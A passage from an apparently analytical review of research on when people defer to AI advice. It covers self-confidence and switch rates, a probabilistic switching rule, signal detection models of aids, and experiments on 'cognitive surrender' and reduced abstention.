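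Takayanagi and colleagues used a task with a definite answer. In their study, 121 people in Britain read short summaries of companies' calls with financial analysts and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over three days. They answered on a slider from −100 (a fall) to 100 (a rise), and the researchers measured self-confidence as the distance from zero. Participants then saw an AI's prediction, with a randomly assigned stated accuracy of 51% or 80%, and answered again. Each person judged 20 companies, for a total of 2,420 decisions.

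The researchers split the decisions at the median level of self-confidence and calculated the switch rate in each half:

| Self-confidence | AI's stated accuracy 51% | AI's stated accuracy 80% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.8% | 44.9% | 42.3% |
| High | 16.0% | 29.8% | 23.2% |

People switched to the AI's answer nearly twice as often when they were less sure of their own. The AI's stated accuracy made a clear difference only to confident people, who switched almost twice as often when it was 80%. Less confident people switched in about 40% of disagreements even when they were told that the AI was barely better than chance.

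Unsure people switched about equally often whether the AI was right (41.2%) or wrong (43.2%). Confident people were a little more selective, switching 27.9% of the time when the AI was right and 20.9% when it was wrong. This is what one would expect if unsure people have little basis for judging the AI's verdict.

In the first of three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight candidates. The students gave an answer and rated their confidence in it on a five-point scale. They then saw the answer of an AI they believed to be right about 76% of the time, and could change their own.

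Students who had rated their confidence lowest adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of disagreements, compared with 35.9% for those who had rated it highest. In a model that adjusted for whether the student and the AI were right, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). For example, a student with an 80% chance of switching at one rating would have about a 70% chance at the next rating up.

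The effect is large, but the evidence for it is limited. Cohen and colleagues chose this analysis after collecting the data, and it includes only 206 disagreements. The average rating across all puzzles was 3.66, so the 81.8% figure may be based on very few ratings of 1.

### Whether doubt is the cause

In each of these studies, people who were less sure relied more on the AI. None of the comparisons shows that their doubt was the reason. Some people may be both diffident and agreeable, and they would supply many of the low ratings and many of the switches. Self-confidence also depends on the case. A puzzle that leaves someone unsure is probably hard, and she may follow the AI because she has given up on it. (In their second study, Colombatto and colleagues did run an experiment, but they assigned the advice at random to see how it changed people's confidence afterwards.)

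To test whether doubt itself makes people rely more on advice, researchers have to change how unsure people are. *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (Gino and Moore, 2007) came close to this by varying how hard a task was, though the advice came from other people rather than an AI. People gave advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones, although the best weight was the same for both. Because the experimenters set the difficulty, the correlation between diffidence and agreeableness cannot explain the result. But besides making people less sure, a harder task may also take more effort, and people may turn to advice to save effort.

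Collins and colleagues changed what people believed about their own ability. In one condition, with about half of the participants, people who had beaten the language model on a topic in a short quiz saw a message on later questions about that topic. It told them they had done better than the model and asked whether they really wanted to see its answer, which then took an extra click. People in this condition looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They looked less often even on biology questions, where nobody had done well enough in the quiz to see the message. The message may have raised their confidence in general or lowered their opinion of the model. On the topics with the message, the extra click was also a nuisance, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall was due to self-confidence.

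Takayanagi and colleagues ran an experiment that could have provided a better test. They wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each company summary, all with the same facts, and randomly chose which version each participant read. People were more confident after reading the positive or negative version than after the neutral one, so tone alone changed their self-confidence. If the positive and negative versions had also lowered the switch rate, that would have been good evidence that self-confidence affects reliance, although tone could also influence people in other ways. They report the effect on self-confidence but not the effect on switching.

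Takayanagi and colleagues claim that "self-confidence shaping", or deliberately changing how sure people feel, could improve the performance of people and AI together by nearly 50%. The number comes from comparing existing groups of confident and less confident people. When the AI was right, confident people switched in 27.9% of disagreements and less confident people in 41.2%, a relative increase of 47.6%. The researchers treat this as the gain from making confident people less sure. A similar comparison for wrong predictions gives a relative fall of 51.6% in the switch rate, which they treat as the gain from making unsure people more confident.

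The first percentage is an increase of 13 percentage points in how often people accept right advice when they disagree with the AI, and neither percentage measures accuracy. Both also rest on the assumption that someone whom a designer has made less sure will behave like someone who was less sure to begin with. The largest difficulty is that the designer would have to lower people's confidence when the AI was right and raise it when the AI was wrong. A system that could reliably tell these cases apart could correct the wrong predictions itself. A more realistic system would adjust people's confidence based on what is known about the kind of case. Takayanagi and colleagues give the example of market shocks, where experts might be more accurate than the AI but too shaken to trust their own judgment.

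### Slope or threshold

People generally seem to defer to the AI less when they are more confident. Switch rates were 42% in the less confident half of the share-price decisions and 23% in the more confident half. In the puzzle study, they fell from 82% at the least confident end of the scale to 36% at the most confident end. Some individuals may still defer however confident they are, as the people who asked for a plan every time perhaps did.

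The results also don't fit a strict threshold shared by everyone. If the threshold on the share-price slider had been below the median, nobody in the more confident half would have switched, and if it had been above the median, everyone in the less confident half would have. The actual rates were 23% in the more confident half and 42% in the less confident half. In the puzzle study, students switched in over a third of disagreements even after giving the highest possible rating, which they would not have done if they had used the AI only to break ties.

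The average switch rate can fall smoothly as confidence rises even if no individual weighs the AI's verdict gradually. Suppose ten people rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Two never switch and four always do. The other four each have a fixed threshold: one switches only at a rating of 1, another at 1 or 2, another up to 3 and the last up to 4. The group's switch rate is then 80% at the lowest rating, followed by 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%. These rates fall steadily and are close to the puzzle study's at both ends, although each person either always switches at a given rating or never does.

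The published figures from the puzzle study don't show whether average adoption falls smoothly as ratings rise, because Cohen and colleagues give rates only for ratings of 1 (82%) and 5 (36%). If the odds fell by the same factor at each step, the rates at 2, 3 and 4 would be about 73%, 61% and 49%. But the rate could also stay at 82% for a rating of 2 and drop to 36% from 3 upwards. The odds ratio of 0.58 can't show which pattern is right, because the model behind it assumes a smooth curve.

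The opposite problem is that a threshold can appear even when the AI influences everyone equally. Suppose people answer on a slider, and the AI's prediction always moves them 30 points towards its own answer. Someone who began at 10 on the other side crosses zero and counts as having switched, while someone who began at 80 ends at 50 and keeps her answer. The switch rate then drops from 100% to zero at a self-confidence of 30, just as it would if people deliberately used the AI only to break ties. Researchers can distinguish the two from slider positions, which show how far the confident people moved, but not from final choices alone.

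Exact ties are also missing. Takayanagi and colleagues' formulas count slider positions above zero as a predicted rise and those below zero as a predicted fall, but assign no answer to zero. Their low-confidence half includes everyone below the median, so it mixes people who were guessing with people who had a moderate opinion. The six students who called the AI's score a tie-breaker may well have described their behaviour accurately. To test this, researchers would need to follow one person through many disagreements, including enough in which she was nearly undecided.

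## The case that following the AI when unsure is reasonable

People switch to the AI's answer more often when they are less sure of their own. The probabilistic argument that they are right to do so depends only on how likely the person is to be right and how likely the AI is to be right.

### The switching rule

A person has looked at the evidence on a yes/no question and thinks her answer has a probability p of being right. An AI that answers a share r of such questions correctly then gives the opposite answer. We assume for now that the AI's mistakes are independent of hers, and that it is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no.

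They can disagree in two ways. Either she is right and the AI is wrong, which has probability p × (1 − r), or she is wrong and the AI is right, which has probability (1 − p) × r. Dividing the second by the first gives the odds in favour of the AI's answer:

odds for the AI's answer = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (r ÷ (1 − r))

The first factor is how much she doubted her own answer, and the second is how strong the AI's verdict is as evidence. Their product is greater than 1 exactly when r is greater than p, so she should switch if the AI is more likely to be right than she is, and otherwise keep her answer.

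If she is 60% sure and the AI is right 80% of the time, the odds are 0.67 × 4, or about 2.7. The AI's answer then has a probability of 0.73, and she should switch. If the AI is right only 55% of the time, the odds are about 0.8 and the probability is 0.45, so she should stay. The same result comes from counting 100 questions on which she is 60% sure:

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 55% of the time |
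|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 33 |
| Only the AI right | 32 | 22 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 27 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 18 |
| AI's share of the disagreements | 32 of 44 (73%) | 22 of 49 (45%) |

When she is exactly torn, p is 0.5, the first factor is 1, and the probability that the AI is right is r. She should then follow any adviser that is better than chance, because her only alternative is to toss a coin. The gain may be small, though. Following an AI that is right 55% of the time gives her five more right answers per 100 questions than guessing would.

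The rule is the threshold rule that Takayanagi and colleagues wrote down, with the threshold set at the AI's accuracy. Under it, a person should follow the AI whenever her confidence in her own answer is below that accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she should defer to it even when she is 75% sure, so using it only to break ties means deferring too little.

As Schemmer and colleagues noted, someone who cannot tell the AI's good verdicts from its bad ones should always follow an AI that is more accurate than she is. In this situation, Berger and colleagues' formula for the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser reduces to p + s × (r − p), where p is her accuracy alone, r is the AI's accuracy and s is her switch rate. With p at 60% and r at 80%, each extra 10 points of switching adds 2 points of accuracy, up to a switch rate of 100%. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal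 Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes probability matching, in which a person defers as often as the AI is right. Here that yields 76% accuracy, compared with 80% for constant deference. In the hotel-review data that Berger and colleagues reused, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so taking more of the advice would have helped them a great deal.

The case for using the AI to break ties is stronger when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose the rater with the algae sentence has narrowed four labels down to two and finds those two equally likely. Suppose also that the AI picks the true label only 30% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other three, so it picks each wrong label about 23% of the time. If it picks one of her two candidates, she should choose that one, even though the AI is usually wrong.

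### Which accuracy counts

The r in the rule is the AI's accuracy on cases like the one in front of her, which may be quite different from its advertised accuracy. Suppose an AI correctly answers 66 of 75 easy questions and 14 of 25 hard ones, so it is right 80% of the time overall. The hard questions are those on which she is only 60% sure of her answer. The AI is right on 56% of them, so she should keep her own answer.

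Shared errors do the most harm when the cases that make a person unsure are also the ones the AI gets wrong. A photograph that is too blurred for a person may also be too blurred for the AI, so the person's doubt is a sign that the AI's verdict may be wrong. Berger and colleagues have evidence that such overlap is common. They tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. In disagreements where the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time. Where the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, although the first person had got all of those cases right. Researchers have to measure separately for each task how far the AI's accuracy falls on cases where people are unsure.

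Once r has been measured on the doubtful cases, the rule holds whether or not her errors and the AI's are independent. On 100 questions where she is 60% sure, she gets 60 right by keeping her answers and 80 by following an AI that is 80% accurate *on those questions*, however much their mistakes overlap. The overlap does affect how likely they are to be right when they agree. In the table above, the two agree on 56 questions and are right on 48 of them, or 86%. If they shared 16 errors instead of 8, they would agree on 72 questions and be right on 56, or 78%. The AI's agreement should therefore reassure her less if it tends to make the same mistakes she does.

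A single r can also be too crude, because an AI may be better at recognising one answer than the other. One of the simulated assistants for Stall Catchers recognised 95% of flowing vessels but only 55% of stalled ones. It rarely called a flowing vessel stalled, so a verdict of "stalled" multiplied the odds that the vessel was stalled by 11 (55 ÷ 5). A verdict of "flowing" multiplied the odds that it was flowing by only about 2 (95 ÷ 45). A player who was 70% sure that a vessel was flowing should therefore have switched if the assistant said "stalled", but a player who was 70% sure that it was stalled should, just barely, have kept their answer if the assistant said "flowing". Under the simple rule, both players would have switched, because the assistant was 75% accurate overall.

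### How a verdict changes the evidence a person needs

Researchers studying alarms had a version of this argument by the 1980s. Bartlett and McCarley trace the usual account of how people use yes/no aids to Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model of 1985, which builds on signal detection theory. An operator looking for a fault gets an impression that varies in strength. Faults give stronger impressions on average, but some give weaker impressions than normal cases do, so she has to pick a cutoff above which she will report a fault. In the model, an alarm lowers that cutoff and silence raises it, so she needs less evidence of her own to report a fault after an alarm than after silence.

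When a missed fault and a false alarm are equally costly, the best cutoff has a simple formula. It appears in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025):

c = ln((1 − q) ÷ q) ÷ d′

Here q is the probability of a fault given the aid's verdict, d′ measures how well the operator can tell faults from harmless cases unaided, and c is how far the operator's cutoff is from neutral. Because d′ is in the denominator, the same verdict should move the cutoff further for an operator who is worse at the task.

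*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) works through a case in which the operator and the aid are equally good at detecting faults (both have a d′ of 1) and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. Without the aid, the operator does best by reporting a fault whenever her impression is above −0.693. This cutoff falls to −1.321 when the aid sounds an alert and rises to 0.313 when it does not. She should therefore report a fault whenever her impression is above 0.313 and report nothing whenever it is below −1.321, whatever the aid indicates. Between the two cutoffs, she should follow the aid.

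So the verdict matters only in borderline cases, but there are a lot of them. If faults and harmless cases are equally common, about half of all cases in this example fall between the two cutoffs. An operator who thinks she uses the aid "only when I can't decide" would probably expect that range to be much narrower.

Acting on a verdict that is probably wrong can also be reasonable when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a doctor is 75% sure that a lesion is harmless, and an AI that is right 65% of the time on such lesions calls it cancer. The verdict raises the probability of cancer from 25% to 38%, so the lesion is still probably harmless. But if missing a cancer is twice as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, she should order a biopsy whenever the probability of cancer is above one third, as it now is.

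Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, add that designers usually set the alarm's threshold in the wrong place. They modelled the operator and the alarm as two noisy, partly correlated sources of information, and found that the best threshold for the alarm alone was not the best one for the alarm and the operator together.

The signal detection account describes what a sensible operator would do, but it is less certain that real operators do it. Bartlett and McCarley report that studies have found operators move their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough. They also point out that anyone who tends to agree with the aid, for any reason, will seem to have moved their cutoff, so the shift is weak evidence that people weigh the aid's verdict against their own impressions.

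### The price of checking

So far the person has had to choose between two answers, but she could often do more work instead. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of doing the task or verifying the AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and rely on the AI when the effort is too great. If that is right, changing the effort or the reward should change how often people over-rely on AI, so over-reliance is not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

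They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone were in pilot tests. When people saw only the suggestion, they followed wrong ones more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. Drawing the AI's proposed path on the maze made no detectable difference in easy or medium mazes, but in the hardest ones, where it saved people the most work, they followed wrong suggestions less often. Writing out the same path as "left, up, right" helped less than drawing it, because the directions were laborious to follow. In one small exploratory condition, the path turned blue wherever it went through a wall, and none of the 15 participants followed a wrong suggestion.

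In the fourth study, 114 people earned a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they followed wrong suggestions less often when the bonus was higher. Rough arithmetic suggests why. The standard pay in these studies was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. If checking would raise a participant's chance of being right from 80% to 100%, it is worth a fifth of a cent when the bonus is one cent, which is less than a second of her time at that rate. When the bonus is 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents, or half a minute. It was therefore reasonable for a participant to take the AI's word for the one-cent mazes.

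The experiments show that people respond to effort and rewards, but not that they strike the right balance between them. Vasconcelos and colleagues used the loose definition of over-reliance, which includes mistakes people would have made anyway, and they did not work out how much checking would have been best. They also note that the stakes were low. In a maze, the participant bears the loss herself, but a bank clerk who saves time by deferring passes the mistakes on to loan applicants, so deferring may be good for the clerk even when it is bad for the applicants.

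### Objections

An obvious objection to the switching rule is that people rarely know r. They may have seen an overall accuracy figure, but seldom one for the cases they find difficult. Chatbots make this worse because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, language models cannot reliably express uncertainty and tend to sound fluent and confident whether or not they are right, so users get little warning of a weak answer. Even the crude policy of deferring to whoever is more accurate requires knowing who that is, and Bartlett and McCarley report that people with automated aids often do worse than that policy would.

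The complaint is weaker the closer the person is to a tie. Someone who is exactly torn can reasonably follow the AI without knowing r, as long as she believes the AI is right more than half the time on questions like this one. Following it makes her less likely to be right only if the AI is worse than chance on these questions, as it can be when experimenters deliberately supply wrong advice. If she is unsure of r, she can use an average, so an AI that she thinks equally likely to be 60% or 90% accurate should count for her as 75% accurate.

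Not knowing r does much more harm when a person leans toward one answer than when they are at a tie. Someone who is right 70% of the time on a group of questions loses 20 points of accuracy by always following an AI that performs at chance on them. This danger is real, since Meyer and Kuchar conclude from earlier experiments that people give too much weight to worthless aids and too little to good ones. The argument therefore gives stronger support for using the AI's verdict to break a tie than for giving way to it when one is fairly confident, even though the rule recommends both.

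People can also misjudge p. Someone who feels torn over questions she usually gets right will get more of them wrong if she defers to a mediocre AI.

Another objection is that doubt may be a reason to do something other than answer. The clinicians who were unsure about a chest X-ray preferred to wait for the radiologist, and the rule doesn't show that they were wrong. Switching when p is 0.6 and r is 0.8 still leaves a 27% chance of error, and asking a specialist would be better than following the AI if she could remove most of that risk with little effort. Berger and colleagues' procedure with a second person was about 4.5 points more accurate than giving people AI advice, averaged over their ten data sets, but it needed that person in 22% to 49% of cases. Sometimes doubt is also the correct response to the question. If the evidence about a claim is mixed, a rater who feels torn has understood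 it, and she should not dismiss her doubt because the AI rated the claim "accurate".

The best reply is that deference is meant for cases where looking further is no longer worthwhile. The rater with the algae sentence had already searched, and she had other sentences to get through. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the related idea that people have limited time and attention, and may rely on a model without checking when a task would take more than they have. A person who checked everything she was unsure of might do worse overall, because she would have less time for the cases where checking is useful. Still, this reply applies only to people who did look or had good reason not to.

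It also treats each case separately. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who keep handing over tasks they could do themselves may lose the skill to do them. A policy that is right for each question today could therefore lower p over the years, and following the AI would then be reasonable more often because the person had become less skilled.

### Good decisions with bad results

A person who follows the switching rule still makes mistakes that are classed as over-reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' table. With p at 60% and r at 80%, she makes 12 of these mistakes in 100 questions and gains 32 right answers. The mistakes do not show that she was gullible because, like the guesser who adopted all 40 verdicts, she cannot know in advance which verdicts to reject.

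Ibrahim and colleagues quote a common definition of over-reliance as either adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system when delegating is undesirable. The first describes an outcome and the second describes a decision, and either can occur without the other. For example, someone who is 95% sure of her answer and switches to that of an AI that is right 60% of the time has only a 7% chance of improving her answer, so switching is a bad decision even if the AI turns out to be right.

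To show that deferring to an AI was unreasonable in a particular case, a critic would have to point to something the person knew or could easily have found out. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers whose court brief cited six non-existent cases. Those lawyers are easy to criticize on this ground, because looking up a citation takes little time and a false one in a court filing can do serious harm. Submitting the brief unchecked would have been just as careless if all six cases had been real.

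## The case that unsure people trust the AI too much

The switching rule assumes that a person knows how unsure she is. Some psychologists doubt that she still knows this after seeing a verdict. They think the verdict removes her doubt as well as giving her an answer, so she never does the searching that the doubt would have prompted. The rater with the algae sentence might have opened one more web page if the blue box had been empty. With "Accurate" on the screen, she may feel that there is nothing left to find out.

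In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call the extreme form of excessive trust "cognitive surrender": adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over one part of a task, such as the arithmetic, and keeps reasoning about the rest. Uncertainty normally prompts people to slow down and think, but Shaw and Nave argue that a fluent, confident answer weakens this prompt. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes users who stop evaluating the AI's outputs as claims and defer to them as judgments.

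If an AI's verdict removes doubt, people who see it should say they don't know less often. Most experiments on AI advice can't detect this, because participants have to give an answer.

### Six questions about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants typed their answers and could always decline to answer. The researchers counted "I don't know", a blank or random typing as abstaining, and a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

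They chose these details because little online text mentions them, so a language model is likely to make something up. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In Study 1a, people in the AI group could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond about 10% of the time. From Study 1b on, they saw one of three answers that the model had given to that question in Study 1a. (Two of these 18 stored answers, white uniforms and a green turtle, are on the paper's own list of acceptable answers, so the AI was right about one time in nine.)

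Studies 2 to 4 also varied the stakes. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. In Studies 3 and 4, a reminder of this rule appeared with every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside the question.

| Study | Participants | AI's answer | Stakes | Abstained without AI | Abstained with AI |
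|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | on request, live | no | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | on request, stored | no | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | on request, stored | no | 17% | 1% |
| | | | yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | on request, stored | no | 32% | 2% |
| | | | yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | automatic, stored | no | 35% | 1% |
| | | | yes | 39% | 7% |

In every version, people with access to the AI almost never abstained. People without AI abstained less often in Study 2, possibly because it asked for confidence ratings, which Marcoccia and colleagues suspect encouraged guessing. Showing the advice automatically made little difference, perhaps because people in Study 3 who had nothing at stake already asked for it on an average of 5.3 of the six questions.

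Answers also became much less accurate. These are the results of Study 4, with wrong answers calculated as whatever was neither right nor an abstention:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| AI, no stakes | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| No AI, stakes | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| AI, stakes | 14% | 79% | 7% |

Without stakes, nearly two-thirds of the extra wrong answers replaced abstentions, and the rest replaced right answers. So some participants must have given the AI's answer to questions they would have got right alone. Someone who copied the AI every time would have been right on about 11% of questions, and the AI groups without stakes were right on 10% in Study 2, 11% in Study 3 and 7% in Study 4.

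Only Study 2 asked people how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. When there were no stakes, confidence averaged 29.6 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it. People without the AI were right 28% of the time, so their confidence was close to their accuracy, but people with it were right 10% of the time. With stakes, confidence averaged 37.7 without the AI and 73.5 with it. People who abstained probably gave low ratings, and more people abstained without the AI, but this explains only a little of the gap. Even if everyone who abstained when there were no stakes had given a rating of zero, the remaining answers from people without the AI would have averaged only about 36.

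The Tom's Guide article *I put ChatGPT to the test* describes an experiment like this one and credits it to researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, but doesn't name them or their paper. In its account, the researchers chose questions that the AI was likely to get wrong, participants could say "I don't know", and nearly half did so when they had no AI. These details match the study by Marcoccia and colleagues, who work in Paris, Rome and Milan, so the article has probably credited their study to the wrong institutions. Counting it as an independent result would be unwise.

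### What the stakes changed

Before Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that higher stakes would make people abstain more, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The second part failed, as the interaction between stakes and AI access was not significant in any of the three studies (p = 0.31, 0.51 and 0.78). In Study 2, abstention hardly changed in either group. In Study 3, higher stakes raised abstention by 9 percentage points without the AI and 6 points with it. In Study 4, the increases were about 5 points without the AI and about 6 with it. People with an AI answer therefore still responded to the stakes, contrary to what one would expect from a strong version of the surrender view. But their abstention rate started so low that it remained far below that of people without the AI.

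Stakes also made people ask for the AI's answer less often, on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3 in Study 3. In Study 4, where people could not avoid seeing the AI's answer, stakes doubled the share of questions they got right, from 7% to 14%. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI access had reduced people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability. They did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere, so some of the improvement could have come from web searches. But then stakes should also have helped people without the AI, and in Studies 3 and 4 they did not.

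In these experiments, people with an AI answer rarely said "I don't know" and felt much surer. Nobody recorded searches, so the experiments did not test the other half of the surrender view, which is that the same people would have kept searching without the answer.

### When abstaining is better than breaking the tie

Someone who is torn needs a tie-breaker only if she has to answer. If she can abstain, she should answer only when her chance of being right is high enough to justify the risk of a mistake. Suppose a right answer gains her g, a wrong one costs her l, and abstaining gets her nothing. Answering is then worthwhile only if

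chance of being right > l ÷ (g + l)

In the film experiments with stakes, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so they should have answered only when they were more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% if a wrong answer loses three times as much as a right one gains, and to 90% if it loses nine times as much.

When people can decline to answer, it is not always true that someone who is evenly torn can follow any adviser that is better than chance. If a wrong label does three times as much harm as a right one does good, a torn rater who can leave the sentence unrated should do so, even after seeing the verdict of an AI that is right 55% of the time. Jain and colleagues' raters had no such choice in practice, because "Can't confidently assess" counted as a wrong answer.

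Fewer abstentions are not a bad sign in themselves, because a good verdict can be a sound reason to answer. If the AI is right on 85% of such sentences, its verdict raises the rater's confidence above the 75% threshold, and abstaining would ignore what she has learned.

In the film experiments, the groups with nothing at stake were penalized no more for a wrong answer than for a blank, so their only reason to abstain was a wish not to claim something they did not believe. The groups with stakes are a better test. Under the payment rule in Study 4, the average participant would have lost about 4 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 39 cents with it. Someone who always abstained would have lost nothing. So people answered slightly too often even without the AI, but the AI's answers made their losses much larger.

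### Whether participants could have known

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain their results, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe. Nobody had told the participants how accurate the AI was, and they did not know which model it was.

The paper's own test of AI assistants suggests that an optimistic guess was reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026. All three failed on Monica's vehicle. By the paper's scoring key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini got the other five right and Claude got three of them, for a total of 13 out of 18, or 72%. Each assistant answered only six questions, once each, so the percentage is very rough. Still, a participant who assumed that an AI assistant would probably know the answers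 would have been right about several of the assistants people were using.

Suppose a participant believed that the AI was right three-quarters of the time. With 10 cents at stake either way, she could expect to gain 5 cents on each question by copying it, and nothing by abstaining. If she was only 30% sure of her own answer, she should have switched to the AI's. She should then have been about 75% confident, which is close to the average rating of 76 in Study 2. Fewer abstentions, fewer right answers and much higher confidence are what we would expect from sensible people who had a false but reasonable belief about this particular AI.

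Attentive participants did have some clues. One stored answer listed Monica Bellucci in the role of Monica, which Paola Cortellesi played. Another described Agatha's birthmark in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* as a pentagram on her neck, but it is on her face and shaped like Mexico. Only someone who remembered the films would have noticed these mistakes. Participants could also have reasoned that a model trained on text would be weak on visual details, though that is a lot to expect of people paid 30 pence.

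As a group, the participants relied on the AI too much, since similar people did better without it. The experiments show that people hardly adjusted to a kind of question on which this AI was very bad, but not that they were careless. This is a danger wherever an AI is right on most questions but wrong on the ones a person happens to ask.

### What feedback would add

A better test would let participants learn how good the AI is. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI gets 80% of such questions right, and a 10% chance that it gets only 20% right. At the start, she gives each answer a 74% chance of being right. If she learns that the first answer was wrong, her estimate for the next one should fall to 62%, and after a second wrong answer, to 42%. With equal gains and losses, she should then stop copying the AI and abstain unless she knows the answer herself. It would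 be hard to defend participants who kept copying after that.

Researchers could also tell some people that the AI is right one time in ten on this kind of question, and others that it is right nine times in ten. If abstention fell as steeply in both groups, the presence of an answer would be the cause. If it fell only in the group told that the AI is usually right, people would be weighing the advice sensibly. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether abstention falls as much when the AI is usually right. They also say they cannot tell whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer because one was available, or lost their sense of doubt because the answer was fluent. Only the last explanation fits the claim that the verdict removes doubt.

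Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments could not abstain, but some got feedback. The task was seven puzzles, each suggesting a quick, tempting but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In Study 1, one group of 121 people solved the puzzles alone, and another group of 238 could open a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. People with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

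The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Shaw and Nave did not ask people for an answer before they opened the chat, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway. Participants without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who "followed" a wrong answer had probably already arrived at it. The change in accuracy is a better guide to the chatbot's influence. People were right 45.8% of the time without the chatbot, 71.0% when it was set to give right answers, and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones.

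Study 2 gave half of its 485 participants a 30-second limit for each puzzle. The limit lowered their accuracy but had little effect on how often they followed wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without it).

In Study 3, 450 people did the puzzles online. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%). They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, which a general loss of trust would not explain. Because they got both the money and the feedback, it is unclear which of the two helped.

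The same group still followed 58% of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave see this as evidence that surrender persists even when people have a reason to think and can see their mistakes. That is fair, though the participants had few chances to learn. They had the chatbot on only six of the seven puzzles, many did not open it every time, and it was right on about half of them. A participant who could not solve a puzzle herself might have done no better by ignoring the chatbot.

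| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All puzzles with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 46% | 71% | 32% | about 51% |
| Study 3, control | 42% | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% | 63% |

The last column shows how the habit affected accuracy overall. Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who had it were somewhat more accurate than people without it in Study 1 and in the control group of Study 3, because its right answers helped them more than its wrong ones hurt. Only the group with incentives and feedback, who did well without the chatbot, gained nothing from it. The overall effect would have been worse if the chatbot had been wrong more often.

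Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy with a system that is statistically superior. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, quotes Shaw as saying that the main issue is whether people can tell when the AI is helping them think and when it is thinking for them.

The experiments do not measure that difference directly. When people had opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender (73.2% of cases across the three studies) and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. Someone who worked through the puzzle and made the tempting mistake herself would count as surrendering, while someone who copied a right answer without reading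 it would not be counted at all. The percentages are based only on what people answered, so they are weak evidence of how much people thought.

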